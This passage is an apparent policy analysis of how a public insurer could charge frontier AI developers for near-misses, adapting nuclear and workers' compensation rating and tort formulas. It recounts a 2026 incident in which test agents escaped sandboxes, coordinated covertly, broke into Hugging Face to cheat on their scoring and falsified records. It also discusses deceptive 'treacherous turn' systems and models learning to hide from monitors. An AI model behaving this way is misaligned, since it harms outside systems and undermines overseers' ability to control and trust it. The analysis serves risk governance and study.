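ANI adjusts premiums a second time, years later, under its Industry Credit Rating Plan. It puts about 75 per cent of each liability premium into a reserve that can be used only for claims and the cost of handling them. After ten years it returns part of the money to policyholders, and the amount depends on the whole industry's losses. The NRC records refunds of 22 per cent of the reserve premiums for 1989 and 92 per cent of those for 2008. By 2018, ANI's insurers had returned $782 million, or about 62 per cent of the reserve premiums paid up to 2008. They keep the investment income earned in the meantime, which makes up around half of what they earn from this business.

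This plan solves the insurers' problem of not knowing the right price, because they can charge enough for a bad decade and return the money if the decade turns out well. But the plan does very little to reward a careful operator. ANI insured 58 reactor sites in 2019. If each had paid the same premium, a $1 million claim at one site would have reduced that site's refund by about $17,000, or less than 2 cents per dollar of loss. By comparison, the employer in the earlier workers' compensation example repaid 67 cents of each dollar of primary loss.

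The refunds also weaken the Engineering Rating Factor. ANI eventually returned 58.6 per cent of the standard premiums for 2004. If it shared the refund in proportion to what each plant had paid, the worst plant got back about $212,000 of its extra $362,500. It therefore paid only about $150,000 more than the best plant, plus ten years' interest on the money that ANI held.

For damage above $500 million, Price-Anderson relies on a deferred premium, which operators pay only after an accident. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, call this an "industry retrospective rating plan". Unlike New York's retrospective plan, under which an employer pays for its own losses, it makes every operator pay for an accident at any plant. Operators owe an equal share of the excess for each reactor, up to about $158 million, and a 5 per cent surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million. Payments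 are limited to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service. With 95 reactors taking part, the first $500 million layer and the deferred premiums can together provide about $16.3 billion for one accident. No accident has yet triggered the deferred premium. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, which was within the $140 million that the first layer then provided.

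Suppose an accident at a site with one reactor causes $10 billion of damage to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident pays its $100 million over slightly more than four years, and so does the operator with the best safety record in the country. An operator that prevents such an accident saves itself 1 per cent of the damage, and its record cannot reduce its share of the cost of a later accident.

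When companies share losses equally, each has a greater stake in its rivals' conduct if the group is smaller. Each of five AI developers would pay 20 per cent of a loss, but all five might be short of money at once if a disaster stopped people from buying AI services. The nuclear scheme has little protection against members failing to pay. In 2020 ANI agreed to advance at most $30 million for one accident if operators defaulted, and it could then reclaim the money from them.

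The deferred premium also would not fully cover the largest losses. Media reports put public damage from the three-reactor Fukushima disaster in 2011 above $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because operators would owe a deferred premium for each of the three reactors. Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

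### Whether so small a charge changes anything

The Engineering Rating Factor costs very little compared with what a reactor earns. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025) reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants generated 56,157 million kilowatt-hours in the year to September 2025. At an assumed price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, its seven reactors earned an average of about $320 million each, or $37,000 an hour. The $360,000 gap between the best and worst plants in 2004 is about 0.1 per cent of that yearly revenue, or ten hours of output. If ANI still uses the same range, the gap at an average single-reactor site in 2025 was $550,000, or fifteen hours of output.

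An unplanned one-day shutdown would cost such a reactor about $880,000 in lost sales, more than either figure, so operators have a strong reason to avoid shutdowns whatever ANI charges. An AI developer can often keep selling its product after a near-miss, so a surcharge might be the first real cost it faces from the event. A surcharge is therefore more useful as an incentive for AI developers than for nuclear operators, provided it is large enough for the developers to notice.

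Two recommendations that ANI made to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 2015 suggest how an operator may respond when the charge is small. At the Sequoyah plant, ANI wanted a programme to monitor drains that reveal leaks from the spent fuel pool, but in 2021 it found that the plant had made no progress. At Watts Bar, it wanted regular inspections inside the tanks that hold water for refuelling. A member of the utility's insurance staff told the TVA Office of the Inspector General that an open recommendation generally adds $40,000 to $90,000 a year to premiums once ANI counts it in the factor. A reactor produces electricity worth that much in between one and two and a half hours.

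ANI charged for the recommendation at Watts Bar in 2020 but had stopped by 2022. The utility's insurance staff credited closer engagement with ANI and fuller replies. The plant did not plan to do the inspections until after 2025, so the charge seems to have improved correspondence with the insurer before it led to any work on the tanks. Managers first told the auditors that they had begun corrective action at Sequoyah in their response to the draft audit, which carried no surcharge.

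Two overdue recommendations at one utility are too little evidence to show whether the factor works. The auditors were looking for unfinished work, and 89 of the 120 groundwater issues they reviewed were complete or needed no further action. Most of the rest were on schedule. But the utility had been slow to respond before. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Nuclear Groundwater Protection Program* (2014) found six weaknesses that ANI and other outside assessors had raised repeatedly between 2009 and 2013, and its auditors thought the delays showed indifference. A government-owned utility may also care less about premiums than a private company would.

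Better performance elsewhere would not prove that the factor works either, because ANI also has a much stronger threat. Breitmaier told WTW that unaddressed hazards can affect whether ANI will insure a site at all. An operator needs liability cover to keep its licence, and no other pool sells it. A surcharge worth a few hours of output may have little effect on whether an operator does what ANI's engineers ask, compared with the possible loss of a whole plant's revenue.

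## Choosing the events to rate and judging what they say about catastrophe

American Nuclear Insurers can choose what to score because its engineers inspect the plants. A public insurer of AI developers would probably start from the events that developers already have to report to governments, but those reporting requirements don't cover most of what it would want to rate. It would need its own list of events to rate and a way to judge how close each one came to a catastrophe.

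### What developers must report now

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) make frontier developers report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define the term identically, in four categories. Three of them require actual harm:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
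- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This narrowness was at least partly deliberate, since an amendment limited some categories to events that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

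The European Union's AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These are incidents that lead directly or indirectly to death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
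| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Near-misses | Some cases of deception | Some cases of deception | Serious cybersecurity breaches, under the code |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Enforceable from January 2027 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

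New York's deadline starts earlier than California's and also ends sooner. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a developer in New York must report once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, while a developer in California need not report until one definitely has. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, changes signed in March 2026 delayed enforcement of New York's law until January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in both states have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

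The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, comes closest to covering near-misses. Signatories agree to report within five days a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including one in which the weights leave the company. They also agree to include related near-misses when they report a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near-miss on its own.

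These definitions have already failed to cover real break-ins by AI systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. The law did not cover similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems either. Arnold and Llerena think the deception category arguably applied to the Hugging Face breach, but they doubt that the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also point out that the reporting requirement is circular, because a developer must establish whether its model was deceptive and dangerous before it has to report, and a main purpose of reporting is to find that out.

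An insurer would learn little from an incident report anyway. The Californian statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a developer to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Those summaries might be more useful to an insurer than the incident reports.

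Several organisations want broader duties. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report anything unexpected, any sign of advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and any safety or security failure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

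Broad definitions work better for reporting events than for charging developers for them, because a developer can report a surprise but can't plan to avoid whatever an official will later find surprising. An insurer could collect reports under a broad definition and charge only for events on a published list.

### Which events should count

An event could go on that list if a safeguard under the developer's control failed or was missing, and that failure is part of a path to catastrophe that the insurer has described in advance. The event would not need to have caused harm, and harm alone would not qualify it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, for example, cost far more than most AI accidents have, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the company can contain a dangerous model.

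Often several parties contribute to an event. Suppose a company builds an app on a developer's model, and a user of the app tricks the model into explaining how to make a pathogen. The user meant harm, the app company (the deployer) didn't check who was asking, and the developer trained a model that could give the answer. French motor insurers halve the premium increase for a driver who was only partly responsible, while NCCI counts accidents regardless of blame. NCCI's approach fits better here because a developer's safeguards exist partly to stop malicious users, so a user's guilt doesn't excuse the safeguards' failure. The deployer should still have a reason to check its users, so the insurer could hold each company responsible for the safeguards it controlled. If the developer has published the model's weights, it controls very little after release, so the insurer would have to rate the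 decision to release them.

The insurer also needs a rule for counting events. NCCI limits what one accident can add to an employer's record, however many people it injures. Property reinsurers often treat all wind damage within 72 hours as one storm. Neither rule works well for AI agents, since a single flaw can let hundreds of them escape over several weeks. The insurer could treat everything with the same cause as one event until the developer has been warned, then count a new event each time the developer carries on without fixing the problem, so that the developer gains by stopping early.

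A developer that runs more agents will have more incidents, so the insurer needs to scale incident counts by a measure of activity, as workers' compensation insurers do with payroll. Hours of agent activity, weighted by the model's capability and access, would be a better measure than the number of users, because millions of people asking for recipes probably create less danger than one test of an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

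Scaling also must not cancel out the danger from growth. If a developer runs ten times as many agents and has ten times as many escapes, its rate stays the same while the public faces roughly ten times the risk. Workers' compensation deals with this by multiplying the modification factor by a premium that rises with payroll. An AI plan would need both a modification factor and a premium that rises with the size of the developer's operations.

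### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to cut them off from the internet and each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that the agents could cheat on it.

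OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials that gave wider access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they reached systems belonging to other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

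The episode was an incident because outsiders suffered real but limited harm. It was also a near-miss, because the harm could have been far worse if agents with the same access had had a more destructive aim, or if the victim had been slower to notice. It was a precursor too, because escaping containment, entering other companies' systems and coordinating without permission are all steps on a plausible path to permanently losing control of an AI system.

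The attack is unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user. Hugging Face had software flaws, and some of its users had left credentials exposed on the internet, but OpenAI could have prevented the attack by itself.

Deciding how many events to count is harder. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message on an improvised board during training on 12 May, and in late May a team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its tests, but by 8 July the agents had found new routes. A rule that groups events by common cause would count all of this as one event, while a rule that counts a new event after each warning could count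 four. OpenAI might dispute the fourth because it had tried to fix the problem.

California's attorney general alleges a much higher figure, saying OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In the earlier credibility example, one event raised a developer's charge by 19 per cent. On the same assumptions, four events would raise it by 83 per cent and eighty would multiply it by 18. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has found the same problem. If that is right, the class average would also rise and OpenAI's surcharge would shrink without any reduction in the danger.

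A rater would also need to know things that a count leaves out. Arnold and Llerena list many of them:

- how hard the sandbox was to escape
- what instructions and incentives the agents had
- how the tested models differed from the ones on sale
- how long detection took, and whether earlier incidents had given warning.

OpenAI has since answered some of these questions. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack, and the company had not applied to it the controls and monitoring that protect its commercial products. But in a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators excluded how effective the safeguards were, how far the compromise went, and how well the company investigated and planned its repairs. A public insurer would have to secure the right to examine those matters before offering cover.

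### How the nuclear regulator scores a near-miss

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power, and they found the fault within about twenty minutes, so an insurer that counted only harm would have had nothing to record. Eighteen months later the same type of failure, followed by the same mistake, partly melted the core at Three Mile Island.

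The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to find such events. Its analysts start from a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core and the probability of each failure. They then adjust the model to match the event, giving anything that failed a failure probability of 1 and leaving anything that worked at its normal probability, so that good luck on the day doesn't lower the estimated risk of core damage.

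For one path to core damage with *n* remaining barriers, the result is:

*q* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ

Here *f*₁ is the probability that the first remaining barrier fails, *f*₂ is the probability that the next one fails if the first already has, and so on. Analysts add up the results for all the paths. If a fault went unnoticed for months without triggering anything, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

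Another one occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held the coolant in. Nobody was hurt and no radiation reached the public, but the NRC's analysts estimated that the hole, together with other defects at the plant, had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over a year. For at least two decades afterwards, the NRC found no other event that added more than 1 in 1,000.

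An insurer can add up these probabilities to estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct and every path to catastrophe begins with a recorded event. Suppose a developer averages ten containment failures a year, one in ten reaches another company's systems, and one in a thousand of those would end in catastrophe. Each containment failure then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. If the insurer scores each failure at that probability, the scores in an average year add up to 1 in 1,000, which is the developer's yearly risk of catastrophe.

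But the insurer must score each path at only one stage. If it scored the ten containment failures and then added a separate score of 1 in 1,000 for the one that reached another company, the total would be twice the true risk.

### What an event tree for AI would need

The table below applies the nuclear method to the Hugging Face breach. The path runs from a contained test to a model that escapes all control and causes mass harm. Three imaginary raters agree on what failed in July but disagree about the other barriers, and all the probabilities are invented.

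| Barrier | In July 2026 | Low estimate of failure | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's containment and monitoring | Failed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Victim's detection and response | Worked | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Model does not seek lasting freedom from control | Apparently held | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Society stops an escaped model before mass harm | Untested | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
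| Probability of catastrophe | | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 100,000 | 5 in 1,000 |

Under the NRC's thresholds, the breach would not count as a precursor at the low estimate, but at the high estimate it would rank close to the hole at Davis-Besse in severity. The estimates differ by a factor of 50,000, mostly because of the two barriers the raters know least about. NRC analysts have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such records of how a society responds to an escaped AI system.

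An insurer could narrow the range by estimating the probability of an event that comes before the catastrophe. The NRC calculates the probability of core damage rather than of public deaths, and at Three Mile Island a damaged core released little radiation. The equivalent for AI might be a model running on computers that its developer can't shut down. Without the last barrier, the estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 100, a factor of 500. The insurer would still need a figure for the last step to turn the estimate into money, but it could use the same figure for every developer, so disagreement about that figure would not change which developers looked riskier.

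Developers can also measure the inner barriers by repeating an event under controlled conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring after learning from the investigation, so the result probably overstates how well it would catch something new. An insurer could ask an independent laboratory to run the same replays with variations the developer had not seen.

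Multiplying the probabilities that each barrier fails understates the risk when one cause can defeat several barriers. In July many agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they thought the test's scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all of them small trials. A model that mastered falsifying its records could defeat containment and monitoring at the same time. The agents' judgement was not an independent safeguard either. During the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the agents on the message board quickly joined in, often after reading messages from the others.

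The method would also let an insurer charge for dangerous conditions even when nothing has escaped. OpenAI's monitoring gap existed before any agent reached Hugging Face, much as the hole at Davis-Besse grew while the plant ran normally. If a developer tests a dangerous model for a month without monitoring, the insurer could estimate how much that raised the risk and rate the month as an event.

### Whether small events track large ones

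Analysing every event in this way is slow and needs experts. A quicker method would be to count small events of all kinds and assume that large ones follow in proportion. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, published the best-known version of this idea in 1931. He estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers later drew the ratio as a triangle and argued that fewer accidents at the bottom would mean fewer deaths at the top.

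Heinrich gave the ratio for accidents of the same kind, but many later users dropped this condition. The American safety engineer Fred Manuele has pointed out that nobody can check the original records, and that minor and serious injuries do not fall at the same rate. He cites NCCI figures from 1999 to 2003, when the frequency of workers' compensation claims fell by about a third for claims below $2,000 but by only 7 per cent for those above $50,000.

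Larger studies since then have reached conflicting conclusions. Hallowell and colleagues (2020) examined 17 years of data and found no discernible link between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths, and that changes in the injury rate were almost entirely random. Yorio and Moore (2018), however, compared more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death. One possible reason is that small and large mining accidents often have the same causes, such as machines and falling rock.

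In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP's managers had taken the refinery's low injury rate as a sign that the site was safe. But that rate mostly reflects hazards such as slips and falls, and is a poor guide to whether a tower will overflow.

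The refinery had more relevant warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious events, and that the tower had run too full in most of its recent start-ups. BP had not properly investigated them. A plan that rated the refinery on injuries would have given it a discount, while one that rated it on releases from the stack would have added a surcharge for years.

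An insurer of AI developers could easily repeat BP's mistake by rating them on complaints about chatbots that invent facts or insult customers, because these complaints are common enough to count with some statistical confidence. Containment failures are rarer and harder to compare, but they could lead to a catastrophe. Industry evidence supports rating small events only where they share a mechanism with the catastrophe.

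Even a relevant event can mislead if the developer can prevent it without becoming safer. Most of the cheating by OpenAI's agents started on tasks they could not solve. None of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could probably have avoided most of the trouble by deleting them. That would have improved its record with little effort, but the sandboxes would have been as weak as before.

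Weil foresaw this problem for extra damages in near-miss cases, and wants the amount to depend heavily on an elasticity, which measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a developer takes the cheapest steps to prevent the smaller event. The elasticity is 1 if steps that cut breaches by 10 per cent also cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent. It is 0 if they leave that risk unchanged, and the charge should then add nothing for catastrophe. So the breach of Hugging Face should carry a large surcharge only if better isolation and monitoring, rather than easier tests, were the cheapest way to prevent another.

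### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil conceded that charging for near-misses cannot deter catastrophes of this kind, and was unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much about them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the hardest case in 2014 and named it the treacherous turn. An AI system with aims that conflict with its developer's might behave well while it is weak, because the developer would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. It would act on its real aims only once it was strong enough to succeed. Until then, its record would look the same as a safe system's.

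As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 80 of 100 systems are safe, 15 are erratic and 5 are waiting for an opportunity to cause harm. Over a rating window, each erratic system has a 90 per cent chance of causing a recorded event, while the safe and waiting systems cause none. On average, 86.5 systems end the window with clean records, of which 1.5 are erratic and 5 are waiting. A clean record therefore lowers the chance that a system is dangerous, meaning either erratic or waiting, from 20 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, which might justify a discount. But the chance that it is waiting rises slightly, from 5 per cent to 5.8 per cent. If waiting systems cause most of the expected harm, the developer gets a discount for little or no reduction in that harm.

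The agents in July 2026 behaved much more like the erratic systems in this example. They discussed their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The breach is good evidence that some dangerous behaviour appears early, but it can't show that all of it will, because a system that was waiting to act would have had good reason to stay off the message board.

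Other catastrophes could happen without warning for simpler reasons. A terrorist who uses a model to build a biological weapon might succeed on the first attempt, after conversations that looked like ordinary research. A new model might also be so much more capable than the last that its developer's record reflects a different kind of risk.

The insurer's surcharges could make warnings rarer. To avoid them, a developer might train a model until its monitors stop finding bad behaviour. That training could make the model safer, or it could teach the model to hide bad behaviour from the monitors, and the developer's record would improve in both cases. An insurer that can't tell which has happened should limit how much a clean record lowers the charge.

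## Setting the size of the charge

After an insurer decides which events to rate and how close each one came to a catastrophe, it must decide how much to charge for each event. A short calculation gives the charge that would make a developer properly careful, but for human extinction that charge soon exceeds what any company could pay.

### Deriving the charge

In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, where *x* is the yearly cost of care, *p(x)* is the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and *L* is the loss it causes. The average number of near-misses a year, *λ(x)*, also falls as care rises. The insurer charges *s* for each near-miss. Ordinary liability makes the developer pay for any harm the near-misses do, so the calculation leaves that harm out.

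At the best level of care for society, the last dollar of care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−*p′(x)*·*L* = 1

Here *p′* is the change in the probability of catastrophe from one more dollar of care. It is negative, which explains the minus sign.

The developer will never pay *L*, so it minimises *x + sλ(x)* instead. It stops spending when the last dollar of care saves it one dollar in charges:

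−*s*·*λ′(x)* = 1

Both conditions hold at the same level of care if:

*s* = *L*·*p′*/*λ′*

In words, the charge should equal the expected catastrophic loss that the public avoids when the developer takes enough extra care to prevent one near-miss. The formula is easier to use in another form:

*s* = (*Lp*/*λ*) × (*p′*/*p*)/(*λ′*/*λ*)

The first part, *Lp*/*λ*, is the average expected catastrophic loss per near-miss, calculated by dividing a year's expected catastrophic loss by the year's near-misses. The rest is a ratio of elasticities, the percentage by which extra care cuts the risk of catastrophe divided by the percentage by which the same care cuts near-misses. If the two percentages are equal, the ratio is 1 and the insurer can charge the average.

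A yearly extinction risk of one in a million is an expected loss of $80 billion a year at the earlier valuation of $10 million a life. If a developer averages two near-misses a year, dividing that loss between them gives a charge of $40 billion each. But suppose that care which halves the developer's near-misses cuts the extinction risk by only 10 per cent. The charge should then be multiplied by 10/50, or 0.2, which reduces it to $8 billion. This matches the benefit of preventing one near-miss a year, which lowers the expected yearly loss from $80 billion to $72 billion.

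The insurer would have to revise the charge often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the largest possible loss from a single incident grows. It contrasts a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company, Wolf River Electric, blamed Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If near-misses follow the same trend, each one represents more danger than before, and a charge based on old averages would be too low.

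### Weil's formula for the courts

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar result for lawsuits. The extra damages proposed for near-misses are punitive damages, which a plaintiff receives on top of compensation for actual losses. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the amount for one plaintiff:

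*S* = *N* × *CP*/*CT* × *EP*/*EA*

- *N* is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that would be too large for anyone to collect.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- *CT* is the total harm within the developer's means that its conduct could be expected to cause.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uncollectable risk with respect to the plaintiff's kind of injury.
- *EA* is the average of that elasticity across all the harms in *CT*.

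Each part has a counterpart in the derivation. *N* is the expected catastrophic loss, *Lp*. *CP*/*CT* divides that loss among cases, as 1/*λ* divides it among near-misses. *EP*/*EA* adjusts each case for how closely its kind of injury is related to the catastrophe.

Weil's worked example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so *N* is $2 billion. Weil would award each of the hundred $20 million in punitive damages.

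That award is right only if the smaller harm was certain to happen, because *CT* is an expected amount. If the chance of harming the participants was one in four, *CT* was $2.5 million and each of them should receive $80 million. The developer would then face a one-in-four chance of paying $8 billion, an expected payment of the required $2 billion. Weil suggests that courts could use the harm a system has actually done in place of *CT*, but a developer would then expect to pay only $500 million for the same risk.

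A public insurer would also have to replace *CP*/*CT* for events that hurt nobody, because with no injured plaintiff *CP* is zero and so is the charge, however close the event came to disaster. The insurer could instead divide *N* by the expected number of near-misses, or weight each near-miss by its precursor score.

The elasticities also work differently in the two formulas. Weil's ratio compares one kind of injury with the average, so it only affects how *N* is divided among the cases. If a developer has just one kind of near-miss, *EP* equals *EA* and the charge in the earlier example is $40 billion rather than $8 billion. Both figures can be right because they apply to different systems. Weil's courts would estimate *N* afresh for each defendant, so a developer that reduced its near-misses without reducing the danger would face the same total bill, spread over fewer cases. An insurer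 that publishes a fixed price in advance can't make that correction. If it charged $40 billion, developers would spend up to that much to prevent a near-miss, even though preventing it is worth only $8 billion to the public.

The fixed price of $8 billion per near-miss gives the right incentive for extra care, but two near-misses a year would bring in only $16 billion against an expected loss of $80 billion. A project that was not worth its risk could therefore still look profitable. The insurer could collect the other $64 billion through a premium based on how many models a developer runs and how capable they are, regardless of its near-misses.

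Any such plan also needs a boundary between ordinary losses and those that count towards *N*. Weil's paper set the boundary at $1 trillion, but Weil told AXRP that courts should start near the current limits of insurance and raise it when a developer proves it can buy more cover. That would stop developers from paying twice for the same risk.

### Judging the risk before or after the event

Weil would set *N* as of the time the developer trained or deployed the system. A jury would ask what a reasonable person would have estimated then, using the information the developer had or should have had. That information does not include the near-miss. The near-miss can help experts decide which paths to catastrophe to examine, and it may show what the developer should have known, but it should not otherwise raise the estimate. Although the near-miss makes it more likely that the system was dangerous,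 it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it.

Experience rating does the opposite and uses the event to revise the estimate. Both approaches can be correct. Suppose that 90 per cent of developers are careful and 10 per cent are careless, and that nobody can tell them apart in advance. A careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of a near-miss in a year and a 0.5 in a million chance of causing extinction. For a careless one, the figures are 90 per cent and 5.5 in a million. The average extinction risk is 1 in a million. A developer that has a near-miss is equally likely to be careful or careless, so its estimated extinction risk rises to 3 in a million. After a clean year, the estimate falls to about 0.56 in a million.

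An insurer reviews every developer each year, so its premium increases and reductions balance, but a court sees only the developers that had a near-miss. If the court used the revised figure, it would charge them for three times the risk that anyone could have foreseen, with no matching refund for developers that had a clean year. Fixing *N* in advance prevents this overcharge.

A public insurer could use both estimates, basing the charge for the past event on the foreseeable risk and the next premium on the revised estimate. Developers would then expect a near-miss to cost them both the charge and higher premiums, so the insurer should subtract the expected premium increase from the charge.

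Foreseeability also gives developers a reason not to look for danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, although society relies heavily on them to do so. Weil's phrase "should have had" is meant to cover a developer that avoids looking. But a court or insurer would still have to work out what the developer would have found if it had investigated.

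### What a developer can pay

At a yearly extinction risk of one in a million, the charges in the earlier example add up to $80 billion a year. At 1 in 10,000, they add up to $8 trillion. A developer that could pay at most $100 billion a year could cover the full charge only if the risk were about 1.25 in a million or lower.

That limit depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the highest yearly risk at which a developer could pay the full charge, assuming that care reduces near-misses and catastrophes by the same percentage.

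| Loss | Able to pay $10 billion a year | Able to pay $100 billion a year | Able to pay $500 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, at $10 million a life | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Extinction, at $1 million a life | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| $16 trillion, the estimated US cost of COVID-19 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 32 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |

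With a ratio of elasticities of 0.2, a fixed price would bring in a fifth as much, so each limit would be five times as high. Counting the lives of future generations would lower the limits for extinction, perhaps enormously. The first column is realistic for a young company, since OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, according to Trout. Even in that column, a company could be charged in full for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic at risks that many people would find alarming, so the limit mainly matters for extinction and losses close to it.

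The last column shows what five developers could pay together if each had $100 billion a year. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. If the five developers shared near-miss charges in the same way, the limit for extinction would rise only fivefold.

Near-miss charges still cover more events, and can take far more money, than liability for the catastrophe itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for frontier developers, but only once their models have caused catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so a near-miss below those thresholds would cost a developer nothing. Under such a rule, the $1 trillion developer in the earlier extinction example would expect to lose at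 most $1 million a year, even if a court still existed to enforce it. Charging for two near-misses a year could take $80 billion from the same company.

A charge that is too small still encourages the cheapest precautions. Suppose the extinction risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and the developer has two near-misses a year. The full charge would be $4 trillion per near-miss, but the insurer charges only $50 billion. Better monitoring costs $1 billion a year and cuts both the near-misses and the risk by 10 per cent. This saves the developer $10 billion a year in charges, so it buys the monitoring. Delaying a model costs $60 billion and halves the near-misses and the risk. The delay is worth $4 trillion to the public but saves the developer only $50 billion, so the developer releases the model on time.

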